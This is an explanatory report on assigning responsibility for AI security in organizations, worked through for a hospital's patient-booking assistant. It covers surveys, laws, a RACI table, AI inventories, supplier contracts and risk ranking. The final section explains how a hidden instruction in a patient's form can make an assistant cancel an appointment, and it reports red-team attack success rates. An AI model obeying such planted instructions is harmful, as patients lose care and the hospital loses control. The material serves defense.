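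| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acuvity, 2025 | Acuvity, which sold AI security software | 275 executives, from directors up, at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 staff | Who has "primary responsibility for AI security" (one answer) | CIO or IT 29%; chief data officer 17.4%; infrastructure or operations 15%; CISO or security 14.5%; chief technology officer or engineering 12.3%; shared 10.1% |
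| Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Google, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions | 300 IT and security professionals | Who leads the protection of AI | Security team 53% |
| IANS and Artico Search, 2026, in Hinton | The two firms, which sell security research and recruiting | 514 CISOs | Who has primary accountability for AI governance | CISO 26%, 11% and 7%, from the smallest companies to the largest |
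| Fastly, 2026, in Erwin | Fastly, which sells security services | Organizations worldwide | Who is ultimately accountable when a breach occurs | CISO 73% |

Governing AI and protecting it are different responsibilities. Governing it includes deciding whether to use it at all, while protecting it might mean running the monitoring software. A CISO can be accountable for a breach of a system they had no part in choosing.

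Acuvity offered "CIO/IT Org" and "Infrastructure/Operations Team" as separate answers, although infrastructure staff often work for the CIO. Together, the two make up 44 percent of responses. The published answers don't include a chief AI officer, so a respondent whose company had put one in charge would have had to choose something else.

Reporting lines make the answers even harder to interpret. CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) found that 64 percent of CISOs report into IT, 11 percent to the chief executive, and about 5 percent each to the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the top lawyer. If a company's CISO works for the CIO and the CISO's staff do all the AI protection, an executive there could truthfully tell Acuvity that the IT organization has primary responsibility, while a security analyst could truthfully tell the Cloud Security Alliance that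 the security team leads.

Survey results also depend on who responds. IT and security professionals see their own departments' work and may not know about an agreement between the chief data officer and the lawyers. A sponsor that sells AI security benefits from the impression that nobody has it under control, and Proofpoint presents the results that way, describing an "ownership crisis."

Some rankings also rest on very small differences. In Acuvity's survey of 275 respondents, the CISO ranked fourth, about one person behind third place. The CIO's lead over the CISO, roughly 80 people to 40, is too big to be chance. The published wording also needs care, because Proofpoint labels a question about likely incidents "select one only" although its answers add up to about 300 percent. That label is probably right for the ownership question, whose answers add up to 98 percent.

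None of the four surveys tested whether companies with one kind of owner for AI security suffered less harm than others. An officer can use them to learn, within limits, which arrangements are common, but not to determine who should lead.

### Roles that the law assigns

For some organizations, the law has already settled part of the question.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each US federal agency responsible for information security. The head delegates authority to the CIO, who appoints a senior information security officer (the CISO). Security must be the CISO's primary duty, and the CISO must head an office with the resources to do the work. Officials who run the agency's programs must also protect the systems that support those programs. The law thus puts the CISO under the CIO, the arrangement that critics in industry dislike, but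 it also requires the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor to evaluate the agency's security each year.

The White House budget office first told federal agencies to appoint a CAIO in 2024, and it kept the requirement in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. The memorandum sets minimum practices, such as testing before use, for AI whose decisions could seriously affect people. The CAIO can waive a practice for a particular system but must justify the waiver in writing, which is close to naming the person who accepts the risk.

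New York's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, requires most banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator to have a qualified CISO. The CISO may work for an outside company, but the licensed firm stays responsible. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and the board must confirm that management has provided enough resources for the security program. The CISO and the highest-ranking executive both sign the annual statement on compliance, which makes it harder for the executive to claim not to have known about a problem.

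The hospital group falls under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA's security rule requires an organization that handles patients' electronic records to identify one security official responsible for developing and carrying out the required security policies. Its privacy rule also requires a privacy official. Neither official needs a particular title, though the group's security official would almost certainly be the CISO. If the group ran hospitals in New York, a 2024 state health rule would also require it to have someone with the title of CISO.

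These security rules cover information and the systems that hold it. They don't clearly make anyone accountable for a dangerous reply when nobody has read or changed a record, so the hospital has to assign that responsibility itself.

The voluntary NIST draft Profile gives some help in four entries on roles, GV.RR-01 to GV.RR-04. The first makes the organization's leaders responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk, and Megas and colleagues add nothing specific to securing AI. For the third, on adequate resources, they ask that staff have enough authority and budget to manage the organization's AI systems. For the fourth, on personnel practices, they ask organizations to define and document the roles and skills needed to manage AI, and to use them in hiring and training.

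The second entry is the most important one for the hospital. Megas and colleagues write that an organization should make a human responsible for an AI system's actions and decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. When the assistant cancels a cardiology appointment, someone already named in writing must find out why and make it right, though that person doesn't have to approve each action. The supplier's contract may shift some of the cost, but it can't take that person's place.

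The draft rates this entry priority 1 for using AI in defense, where a program might automatically block a legitimate user, but only priority 3 for securing AI systems. The hospital's assistant also acts automatically when it changes patients' bookings, so the hospital has good reason to treat the entry as urgent.

### Authority to match accountability

An officer who is accountable for a result needs enough power to affect it. If the CISO is accountable for the assistant's behavior but the head of outpatient services can rewrite its instructions at any time, naming the CISO in the table does little to protect patients and mainly determines who will be blamed. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could be blamed for incidents they couldn't prevent.

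Erwin writes that a vulnerability may belong to one team, the affected servers to another and the response to a third, while the company holds a single executive accountable. In Fastly's survey, 73 percent of organizations held the CISO ultimately accountable for a breach, but IT operations helped manage incidents at 69 percent and cybersecurity teams at 64 percent. Respondents were evenly split on whether ownership was clear, at 43 percent each. Erwin wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to fix a known risk, and who accepted the risk if the company delayed the repair. CISOs are increasingly worried about personal liability, so they have their own reasons to want those answers on record.

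Fastly also found that half of "AI-first" organizations lacked clear accountability, compared with 23 percent of the others, and that the AI-first group took 6.8 months to recover from incidents, while the others took 3.9. Companies that put AI first probably have more systems, and more complicated ones, which could explain both differences, so the figures don't establish that unclear accountability slows recovery. Nick Kakolowski of IANS told IT Brief New Zealand that long-term confidence about managing AI risk comes partly from clear accountability, but a badly protected company can also be confident. The argument for matching authority to accountability rests mostly on common sense, which seems good enough here.

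A company can close the gap by giving the accountable officer more power or by making the person who already has the power accountable. Under the first option, a CISO who can refuse anything but doesn't answer for patients waiting on the phone will probably refuse too much, a risk that CISOs' advocates tend to overlook. The second option is often better. BCG's *Cybersecurity at the Speed of AI* describes a model in which the CISO writes the policies and standards, technology teams are accountable for carrying out many of them, and the CISO can hold those teams to it.

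At the hospital, the CIO's engineers patch the assistant's servers, so the CIO should be accountable for the patching. The CISO sets the deadline, checks whether the engineers met it and can take a missed deadline to the chief executive. The CISO might also have the power to delay the assistant's release by up to two weeks, a limit that discourages casual refusals. The chief executive would then decide in writing, to discourage overruling the CISO without careful thought.

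European law will soon require something similar. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A well-trained junior nurse whom nobody would listen to wouldn't qualify, because she would lack the authority.

### Separating the person who runs a system from the person who may stop it

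Some authority over an AI system should belong to someone other than the person who runs it. Accountants apply the same principle when they forbid one employee to both approve and send a payment. The CIO answers for uptime, which a shutdown reduces, and so has a reason to wait for more evidence when the first ambiguous signs of an attack appear. People who built a system may also explain away its odd behavior because they know so many harmless causes.

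Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, along with a "decision-rights map" of who can approve the system and who can pause or restrict it. The company should decide in advance which events automatically trigger a pause. For the hospital's assistant, the business owner is the head of outpatient services and the technical owner is the CIO. The CISO is the natural choice as risk oversight owner for security.

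The separation has no practical effect if the CIO is the CISO's boss and can overrule the CISO. Moving the CISO out of IT would fix this. A narrower fix would be for the CISO to answer to the chief executive on decisions to halt a system, even if the CISO reports to the CIO on everything else.

The main objection to giving a security officer the stop button is that the officer sees the attacker in the system but not the patients who need help immediately, and so may not understand the harm that stopping the assistant could do. That is a good reason to let clinical staff halt the assistant too, and to require a plan for patients in advance. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision with the CIO, because the CIO doesn't see those patients either.

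Making the assistant easier to stop than to restart also helps. A mistaken halt of the booking tool at night might inconvenience a few dozen patients until morning, while a mistaken restart lets the attacker back in. So the hospital can let either the security officer on duty or the nurse in charge halt the assistant without asking permission, and not punish them if the halt proves unnecessary. Someone else then decides, more slowly, whether to restart it.

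### A RACI table for the hospital's assistant

The table below applies if the hospital has no CAIO. If it appointed one, that officer could take over the list of AI systems and perhaps the training data, but shouldn't take over the halt.

| Task | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a current list of AI systems | CIO | IT staff | CISO, purchasing staff | System owners |
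| Write the rules on unsafe replies and the longest safe waits | Chief medical officer | Doctors and nurses | CISO, head of outpatient services | CIO |
| Run the assistant and limit its permissions | CIO | IT engineers | CISO, head of outpatient services | Chief medical officer |
| Record the source and rater of each training message | Head of data science | Data scientists, nurses who rate messages | CISO, privacy official | Chief medical officer |
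| Attack the assistant in tests | CISO | Red team | Nurses, data scientists | CIO, head of outpatient services |
| Accept the residual risk and approve release | Head of outpatient services | Head of outpatient services | CISO, chief medical officer, lawyers | CIO, chief executive |
| Watch for attacks and find out how they worked | CISO | Security analysts | Data scientists, supplier | CIO, privacy official |
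| Halt the assistant | CISO | Security officer on duty or nurse in charge, either one alone | Nobody beforehand | CIO, chief medical officer, head of outpatient services |
| Look after patients while the assistant is off | Head of outpatient services | Nurses on call | Chief medical officer | CISO |
| Restart the assistant | Head of outpatient services | IT engineers | CISO, chief medical officer | Chief executive |
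| Correct harmful replies, ratings and bookings, including those with no break-in | Chief medical officer | Nurses, data scientists | CISO, head of outpatient services | CIO, lawyers |

The head of outpatient services accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after the protections are in place. The assistant serves that department, so its head can weigh the remaining danger against the danger of leaving patients on hold, though the head may also be the person most eager to approve it. If the CISO accepted the risk, the security staff would be approving a service that they don't manage, and the department could treat safety as settled.

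If the CISO or the chief medical officer objects and can't resolve the objection with the head of outpatient services, the chief executive decides whether to release the assistant or, later, restart it. The acceptance of risk must also be specific and have an end date. "I accept the cyber risk" is too vague to be useful. A useful version might read: "In tests, 2 of 400 hostile documents got the assistant to change a booking. None changed its advice about chest pain. I accept this until March 31, with a nurse confirming every cancellation." On April 1, the hospital would have to test the assistant again or remove it.

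The CISO is accountable for the halt and must ensure that the button works at any hour and that the people on duty know when to use it. Someone else may press it. The row lists nobody to consult beforehand because a required phone call could prevent the halt.

The chief medical officer is responsible for harmful outputs that don't result from a break-in. If the urgency model underrates a heart attack through ordinary error, the CISO has no attacker to find and nothing to repair, and the CIO's servers have worked as they should. Without this row, the family's complaint might go from office to office for weeks. To be accountable for these outputs, the chief medical officer needs the power to change a safety rule, to demand that the data scientists correct the model, or to have nurses check a whole category of ratings in the meantime.

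Often nobody knows at first whether there was an attack, because a hostile leaflet and an honest mistake can produce the same bad reply. If responsibility depended on the cause, the two officers could spend the first day arguing over whose problem it was. In the table, the chief medical officer is responsible for harm to patients whatever the cause, and the CISO is responsible for the search for an attacker, so both can start at once.

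The officers can check the table by rehearsing an incident. Deloitte suggests regular exercises for situations such as a compromised model or a supplier's outage. Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, a nurse notices that the assistant has told a man with chest pain to wait three weeks. The nurse in charge halts the assistant and has someone call the patient. The security officer on duty searches the attachments and finds the leaflet. The chief medical officer's deputy orders a review of every reply about chest pain since Friday. When the group reaches the row on looking after patients, the head of outpatient services admits that the phone line closes at eight on weekends, so it would already be closed.

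## Finding every AI system, including those bought from suppliers

That rehearsal was possible because everyone knew the assistant existed. If a clinic had signed up for its own chatbot with a departmental credit card, the security officer on duty wouldn't have known what to halt. The CIO is accountable for keeping a current list of the hospital's AI systems. The CISO uses the list to decide which systems to test and monitor, and to find out which are affected when a supplier announces a break-in.

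The list will probably be longer than the officers expect. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* classes 45 percent of employees as regular users of AI on company devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier. At a group with 6,000 staff, that would be 2,700 people. The number may be lower at a hospital, where many nurses share computers, but it would still surprise officers who thought the group had two models.

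CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), a template for security leaders, schedules the inventory for the first 30 days of a 90-day program, before any pilot projects begin.

### Where to look

Purchase records are the easiest place to start. Invoices, contracts and expense claims show which AI tools the hospital pays for. They miss free tools and AI added to software the hospital already has. For example, the supplier of the patient records system might add a "summarize this patient" button in an update without sending a new invoice.

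Network logs record which websites the hospital's computers contact, so staff can compare those sites with a list of known AI services. This catches free tools but misses phones on mobile data, models that run entirely on a laptop, and AI that a supplier uses on its own servers. The logs also don't usually show what anyone typed, because the connection is encrypted. Data loss prevention software, which checks what people paste and upload, can show some of this. In Verizon's data from such software, people sent source code to outside AI models more often than any other type of material.

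Sign-in logs list only the services that staff reach through the company's own login system, so they miss most employee use of AI. According to a summary of the 2025 edition of Verizon's report by DomainTools, a security company, 72 percent of employees who routinely used AI on company devices did so under a non-company email address, and another 17 percent used a company address but bypassed the company's login system. Sign-in logs would therefore have shown only about one in nine of these employees.

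Scans of the hospital's computers list installed programs and browser extensions. Some extensions can read whatever page is open, including a patient's record. Akamai, which sells security products, warns in its *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) that extensions for browsers and programming tools go unnoticed in most organizations. Scans don't reach personal devices and may not reveal which features of an approved program use AI.

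To find what the hospital's own engineers have built, staff can search the code repositories for model files, AI libraries and the keys that programs use to connect to AI suppliers. This search will miss scripts kept on a laptop or in a spreadsheet.

The register of machine accounts lists logins that belong to software. An agent that changes bookings needs permission to change them, so the register is a good place to find agents. If the CIO's staff have time for only one search, they should probably search this register, because it lets them find the systems that can act. They will miss any agent that works through an employee's own login, because the records show its activity as that employee working unusually fast. CyberRisk Alliance advises giving every agent an owner, permissions and logs, as if it were a member of staff, which would make such agents easier to spot.

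The CIO can also offer an amnesty, under which staff who declare their AI tools by a certain date face no punishment. This can reveal tools on personal phones, which the other searches can't. It misses people who don't trust the promise or don't realize that a tool uses AI. Senior managers have to take part too. A survey in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) found them nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favor speed over AI security controls. It might help if the chief executive declared a tool first.

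Comparing the results of two searches gives a rough estimate of how many tools both missed. Suppose the network logs reveal 30 tools and the amnesty reveals 20, with 12 on both lists. The amnesty caught 12 of the 30 tools in the logs, or 40 percent. If its 20 tools are also 40 percent of all tools, there are 50 in total. The two searches found 38 different tools, so about 12 are still missing. But both searches will miss a tool on the phone of someone who fears punishment, so the true number is probably higher.

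### What to record about each system

The table shows the hospital's record for its assistant, which would be more useful at 11 p.m. on a Saturday than a list of product names.

| Field | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of outpatient services, and a deputy |
| Model and version | The rented language model's exact version; the urgency model's version and training date |
| Data it can reach | Patients' messages, attachments and records; the clinics' calendars |
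| Tools | Looking up records; making, changing and canceling bookings |
| Untrusted inputs | Anything a patient types or attaches, including letters that other people wrote |
| Worst possible action | Telling a patient who is having a heart attack to wait three weeks |
| Supplier | The language model's supplier, with a phone number that someone answers at night |
| Way to switch it off | How to disable the booking tool alone, how to stop everything, who may do it, and when staff last tried it |

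Owners are likely to get the "worst possible action" wrong, because they think about what a system is for. Suppose a department uses a tool that summarizes meetings and has access to email so that it can send out the summaries. The owner might write "an inaccurate summary," but an attacker who controlled the tool could send the department's confidential messages to a stranger. The CISO's staff should fill in this field with the owner, starting from what the system has permission to do.

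For important systems, the record also needs an "AI bill of materials", which lists the parts of the system's supply chain. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, from data sources and model weights to software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the CISO's staff can search these lists to find the affected systems instead of asking every department.

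An inventory goes out of date quickly. The CIO can slow this by requiring an inventory number before IT creates a machine account or the finance department pays an AI supplier. Owners can then confirm their entries each quarter.

### Whether to ban shadow AI

Thapa and colleagues define shadow AI as the unapproved or undocumented use of AI without formal risk assessment, security review, logging or oversight. So a tool that a manager approved verbally but nobody documented may also count.

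In Verizon's full report, the 45 percent figure counts all employees who regularly use AI, whether or not their employer authorized the tool. The company's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly presents it as a measure of shadow AI. The share of users with non-company accounts is a closer measure. It fell from 72 to 67 percent, but total use tripled, so the number of people using such accounts rose from about 11 to about 30 per 100 employees.

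An IBM study of 602 organizations that had suffered a breach found that shadow AI was involved in 43 percent of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Over two-thirds of the organizations had no process for limiting shadow AI. Because "involved" is a loose term, the 43 percent may include breaches that would have happened anyway.

Some security specialists, such as Aditya Sood of the networking company Aryaka in Computer Weekly's *Fortifying the future*, advise companies to block all AI tools they haven't approved. Hospitals have more reason than most to follow this advice. A nurse who pastes a patient's history into a free chatbot gives it to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. HIPAA generally forbids this, and the hospital can't get the history back.

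People break bans on AI tools. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using forbidden AI tools. Even if the true share were half that, a ban alone would leave many people using the tools and make it harder for the CIO to identify them.

Slow approval seems to be one reason teams use AI systems without asking. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, held with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some organizations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects, and some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS sells AI services and gains from faster approval, but the explanation is believable. CyberRisk Alliance, whose audience is security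 staff, also recommends giving teams a clear way to experiment safely rather than imposing vague restrictions.

None of these sources compares companies that banned tools with companies that offered approved ones, so the choice is a matter of judgment. The hospital should probably do both, but offer approved tools first. It can give staff an approved chatbot under a contract that protects patients' data, and promise to decide within a week on requests for any other tool that doesn't touch patients' records. Then it can block unapproved tools on its own computers. If it blocks them first, staff will use them on their phones, where the CIO can't monitor their use. An approved tool has to be nearly as good as the blocked one, or staff will switch to their phones anyway.

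### Who secures what

A supplier takes over some of the security work, and how much depends on what the hospital buys. Huang and Huang divide the duties according to three common ways of buying cloud computing. The table shows their division applied to the hospital.

| Arrangement | Example | The supplier secures | The hospital secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished service | A subscription that turns doctors' dictation into notes | The model, the application and the servers | Settings, staff accounts and what staff put in |
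| Hosted model | The assistant's language model | The model and the servers it runs on | The same, plus the application, its instructions, its connections to other systems and any training data the hospital adds |
| Model the hospital runs itself | The urgency model | The building and hardware, if the hospital rents them | Everything else, including the weights, the training data and software updates |

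Misunderstandings are most likely with the hosted model. A supplier can train its model to resist hidden instructions but doesn't know that this customer has connected the model to cardiology bookings, so only the hospital can decide what the assistant is able to do if it follows such instructions.

Officers should settle which duties belong to the supplier and which to the operator before an incident occurs. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone tampers with the documents that a power company's AI assistant reads, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. Uncertainty about who is responsible for which duties is one thing that slows the response.

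### What to ask for in the contract

The contract terms Sood lists are security standards, data privacy, liability for breaches and the right to audit the supplier. A contract for an AI system also needs some more specific terms.

The supplier should report an incident within a fixed time of first suspecting a break-in, perhaps 24 hours. If the deadline runs from confirmation instead, the supplier can investigate for weeks before it has to tell anyone. The hospital should also be able to download logs of what the model received, what it returned and which account made each request. Without these logs, the CISO's staff would lack much of the evidence they need to investigate the hostile leaflet.

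The supplier needs to notify the hospital before changing a model, because a change that improves it for most customers can make it worse at recognizing chest pain. Thirty days' notice, with the old version still available, would let nurses run their test messages through both versions. An urgent security fix may have to arrive sooner, and the contract can allow that if the supplier tells the hospital the same day.

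The hospital should ask for the results of the supplier's own attack tests on the version it is buying, and for permission to run its own tests. Useful results include how many attacks the testers attempted, what kinds they were, and how many succeeded.

Under the last term, which covers data, the supplier shouldn't train on patients' messages, should delete them after an agreed time, and should name every other company that receives them. It should also name the model its product is built on, which isn't always obvious.

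A hospital group of this size can't dictate terms to a giant AI company. If it has to choose, it should push hardest for terms on incident notice and data use, because it can't easily replace those with its own work. It can log what it sends and receives, and test a model itself. The CISO should write the security terms before purchasing staff choose a supplier, since the hospital has little bargaining power after it signs.

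### A break-in through a chatbot

In 2025, attackers compromised Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the attackers abused this connection to steal OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service use another without a password, and refresh tokens, which obtain new keys when the old ones expire. The security company Zscaler was among the customers that suffered a data breach, but it said the attackers had not directly compromised its own infrastructure.

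The attackers wanted the access that customers had granted to the chatbot, and they didn't have to trick its model to get it. The same attack could have worked on any software with such a connection. IBM's study suggests that this is typical. More than 20 percent of the organizations in the study had suffered a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27 percent each, were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems.

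Salesloft was in the best position to prevent the theft. Among a customer's officers, the CIO probably had the best chance of limiting the damage, since the CIO's staff usually approve such connections. Those staff could let the chatbot create new sales contacts but not read old ones, and make its tokens expire quickly. The CISO could notice a chatbot downloading thousands of records and cancel its tokens, though by then some records would already be stolen. Both officers would need to know the connection existed, and if a marketing manager set it up with two clicks, they would learn of it only from the inventory.

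Verizon found that third parties, including suppliers of all kinds, were involved in 48 percent of breaches, a 60 percent increase from the year before. Some of that increase may come from better counting, because Verizon also expanded its data on large extortion campaigns. Only 23 percent of third parties had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

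### Downloadable Chinese models

The hospital could run its own language model instead of renting one. Many of the best candidates are Chinese "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People disagree about whether American organizations should use them.

In an investigation published on November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees call the models a growing risk (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace such equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into another product without disclosing its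 origin.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an example from the investigation. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. A hospital whose programmers used Cursor could have been relying on a Chinese model without knowing.

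The chairs also worry about hidden behavior. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A hospital's requests would rarely mention such topics, but the finding suggests that a model can have weaknesses a buyer's ordinary tests wouldn't reveal.

Just Security describes US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such weak safeguards are a serious problem for the public, but they have little bearing on whether the hospital should use the model, because criminals can download it either way. The hospital needs to know how often a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and its red team can measure that for each model the hospital is considering.

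The case for using the Chinese models rests partly on cost and partly on privacy. The chairs accept that the models are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, found that their developers prioritize efficient models that customers can adapt to many uses. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese AI apps send users' data through servers in China, but most users of the open-weight models run them on their own computers. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and according to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. A hospital that ran the model on its own servers could keep patients' messages inside the building, which it can't do with a rented American model, but it should still block the Chinese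 apps.

A supplier also can't suddenly change or withdraw a model that a company has downloaded, though it might never release a successor. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely but keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Customers outside the United States face a similar risk with American suppliers. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the US government put export controls on Anthropic's latest products in June 2026 and later removed them.

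The comparison with Huawei probably exaggerates how hard it is to stop using a Chinese model. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A hospital has fewer engineers and might take longer, but it wouldn't have to remove equipment from phone masts.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. These are only proposals, but healthcare often counts as critical infrastructure, so a hospital that builds on a Chinese model now might have to replace it if the ban became law.

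The savings probably aren't worth that risk for the patient assistant. A Chinese model seems fine for sorting comments about the cafeteria if it runs on a server with no connection to the internet or to patients' records. That isolation is sensible for any downloaded model, including American ones, since the hospital can't fully inspect their weights either. The CIO should record the model's origin in both cases.

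### Which systems to deal with first

Suppose the inventory turns up two systems besides the assistant. One checks drug doses for the hospital's pharmacists, and only they can send it anything. The other is a public chatbot that tells visitors about parking and visiting hours. The CISO's staff score each system from 1 to 5 on how much harm its worst action could do, how hard that harm is to reverse, and how exposed the system is to attackers, then multiply the three scores.

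| System | Worst action | Harm | Irreversibility | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient assistant | Tells a patient who is having a heart attack to wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Visitor chatbot | Gives families the wrong visiting hours | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| Dose checker | Approves a fatal dose | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

The assistant clearly comes first. But the visitor chatbot, which can waste an afternoon, ranks above a system that can help kill someone.

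The scores are ordinal, meaning that a 5 is worse than a 4 but not by any particular amount. Multiplying them treats a 5 as five times as bad as a 1. The staff could just as well have labeled the top of each scale 10 without changing the order of the systems on any scale. The dose checker would then score 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 and the visitor chatbot 2 × 3 × 10 = 60, so the two would swap places even though neither system had changed. Adding the original scores puts the dose checker ahead, 11 to 10, but other labels could reverse that too.

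Attackers will reach the public chatbot far more often, which is a fair argument for the original ranking. The hospital can account for this by multiplying probability by harm, as long as both are real quantities. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that an attacker manipulates the dose checker and seriously harms two patients, and a 1 in 2 chance that one manipulates the chatbot and causes 100 wasted trips. The expected yearly harm is 0.01 patients seriously harmed through the dose checker and 50 wasted trips through the chatbot. The chatbot should come first only if the hospital considers 5,000 families making a wasted trip worse than one patient being seriously harmed. The probabilities are guesses, but people can argue about them, which is hard to do with a score like "exposure: 5."

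When nobody can make even a rough guess, a series of questions works better than a score. Markovic describes how staff at the Brazilian bank Bradesco answer whether a project uses personal data, whether it works in real time and whether a person has to supervise it. Together, the answers determine how risky the bank considers the project and which protections it needs. The hospital could first ask whether a system's worst action could kill or permanently injure someone. If so, the system goes in the top group, however few people can reach it. Within each group, the systems most exposed to attackers come first. That puts the assistant first, the dose checker second and the visitor chatbot last.

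In a hospital, people can imagine how almost any system might contribute to a death. If most of the inventory ends up in the top group, the ranking is useless. The officers could require anyone who proposes a system for that group to describe, in two or three sentences, how an attack would lead to an injury and why no doctor, nurse or pharmacist would be likely to stop it.

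## Limiting what a manipulated AI system can do

The patient assistant came first in that ranking. The hospital can make it harder to fool, mainly by renting a model that resists attacks well, but the officers should assume that some hidden instructions will still work and limit in advance how much harm one could do.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted much the same in December 2025. The reason is how language models process text.

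### How a document becomes a command

Take the heart patient's pre-appointment form, with its hidden instruction in white letters.

1. The hospital's software extracts the form's text, which loses its color, and adds it to the long text that the model will read. It may add labels to show where the form begins and ends.
2. Another program cuts the long text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The labels become tokens too.
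3. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and repeats this until its output is complete. Training has made it likely to follow instructions, and likely to prefer the operator's instructions to those in a document. Both are only tendencies.
4. A request to use a tool is also text. If the model writes a request to cancel the appointment, ordinary software passes it to the scheduling system.
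5. The scheduling system checks whether the assistant's account may cancel appointments. It may, so the patient loses the slot.

Programmers fixed a similar flaw in databases by sending the command separately from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy." A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. In this case, the assistant has the right to cancel things and the form's author does not.

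Better training and clearer labels improve the odds at step 3. At steps 4 and 5, ordinary software can refuse a request every time.

### How often attacks succeed

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes an influential early test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI staff gave an agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated workplace and planted instructions in the data it had to read. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest standard attack worked 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and measuring them on others. The best one worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings,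 which they were not designed for.

Both tests used the same model. A low attack success rate measures how well a model resisted particular attackers, and it can rise quickly when an attacker studies the model.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and then gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an advantage over a stranger attacking the hospital because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale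 Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way around. A hospital that chooses a weak model is therefore also exposed to attacks developed for other targets.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5.1 has newer figures. Gray Swan, the security firm that hosted the competition, took 1,804 attacks from its contests and tried them on models that hadn't been in those contests. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2 percent for the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. In scenarios where the agent works through tools, as the hospital's does, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.0 percent.

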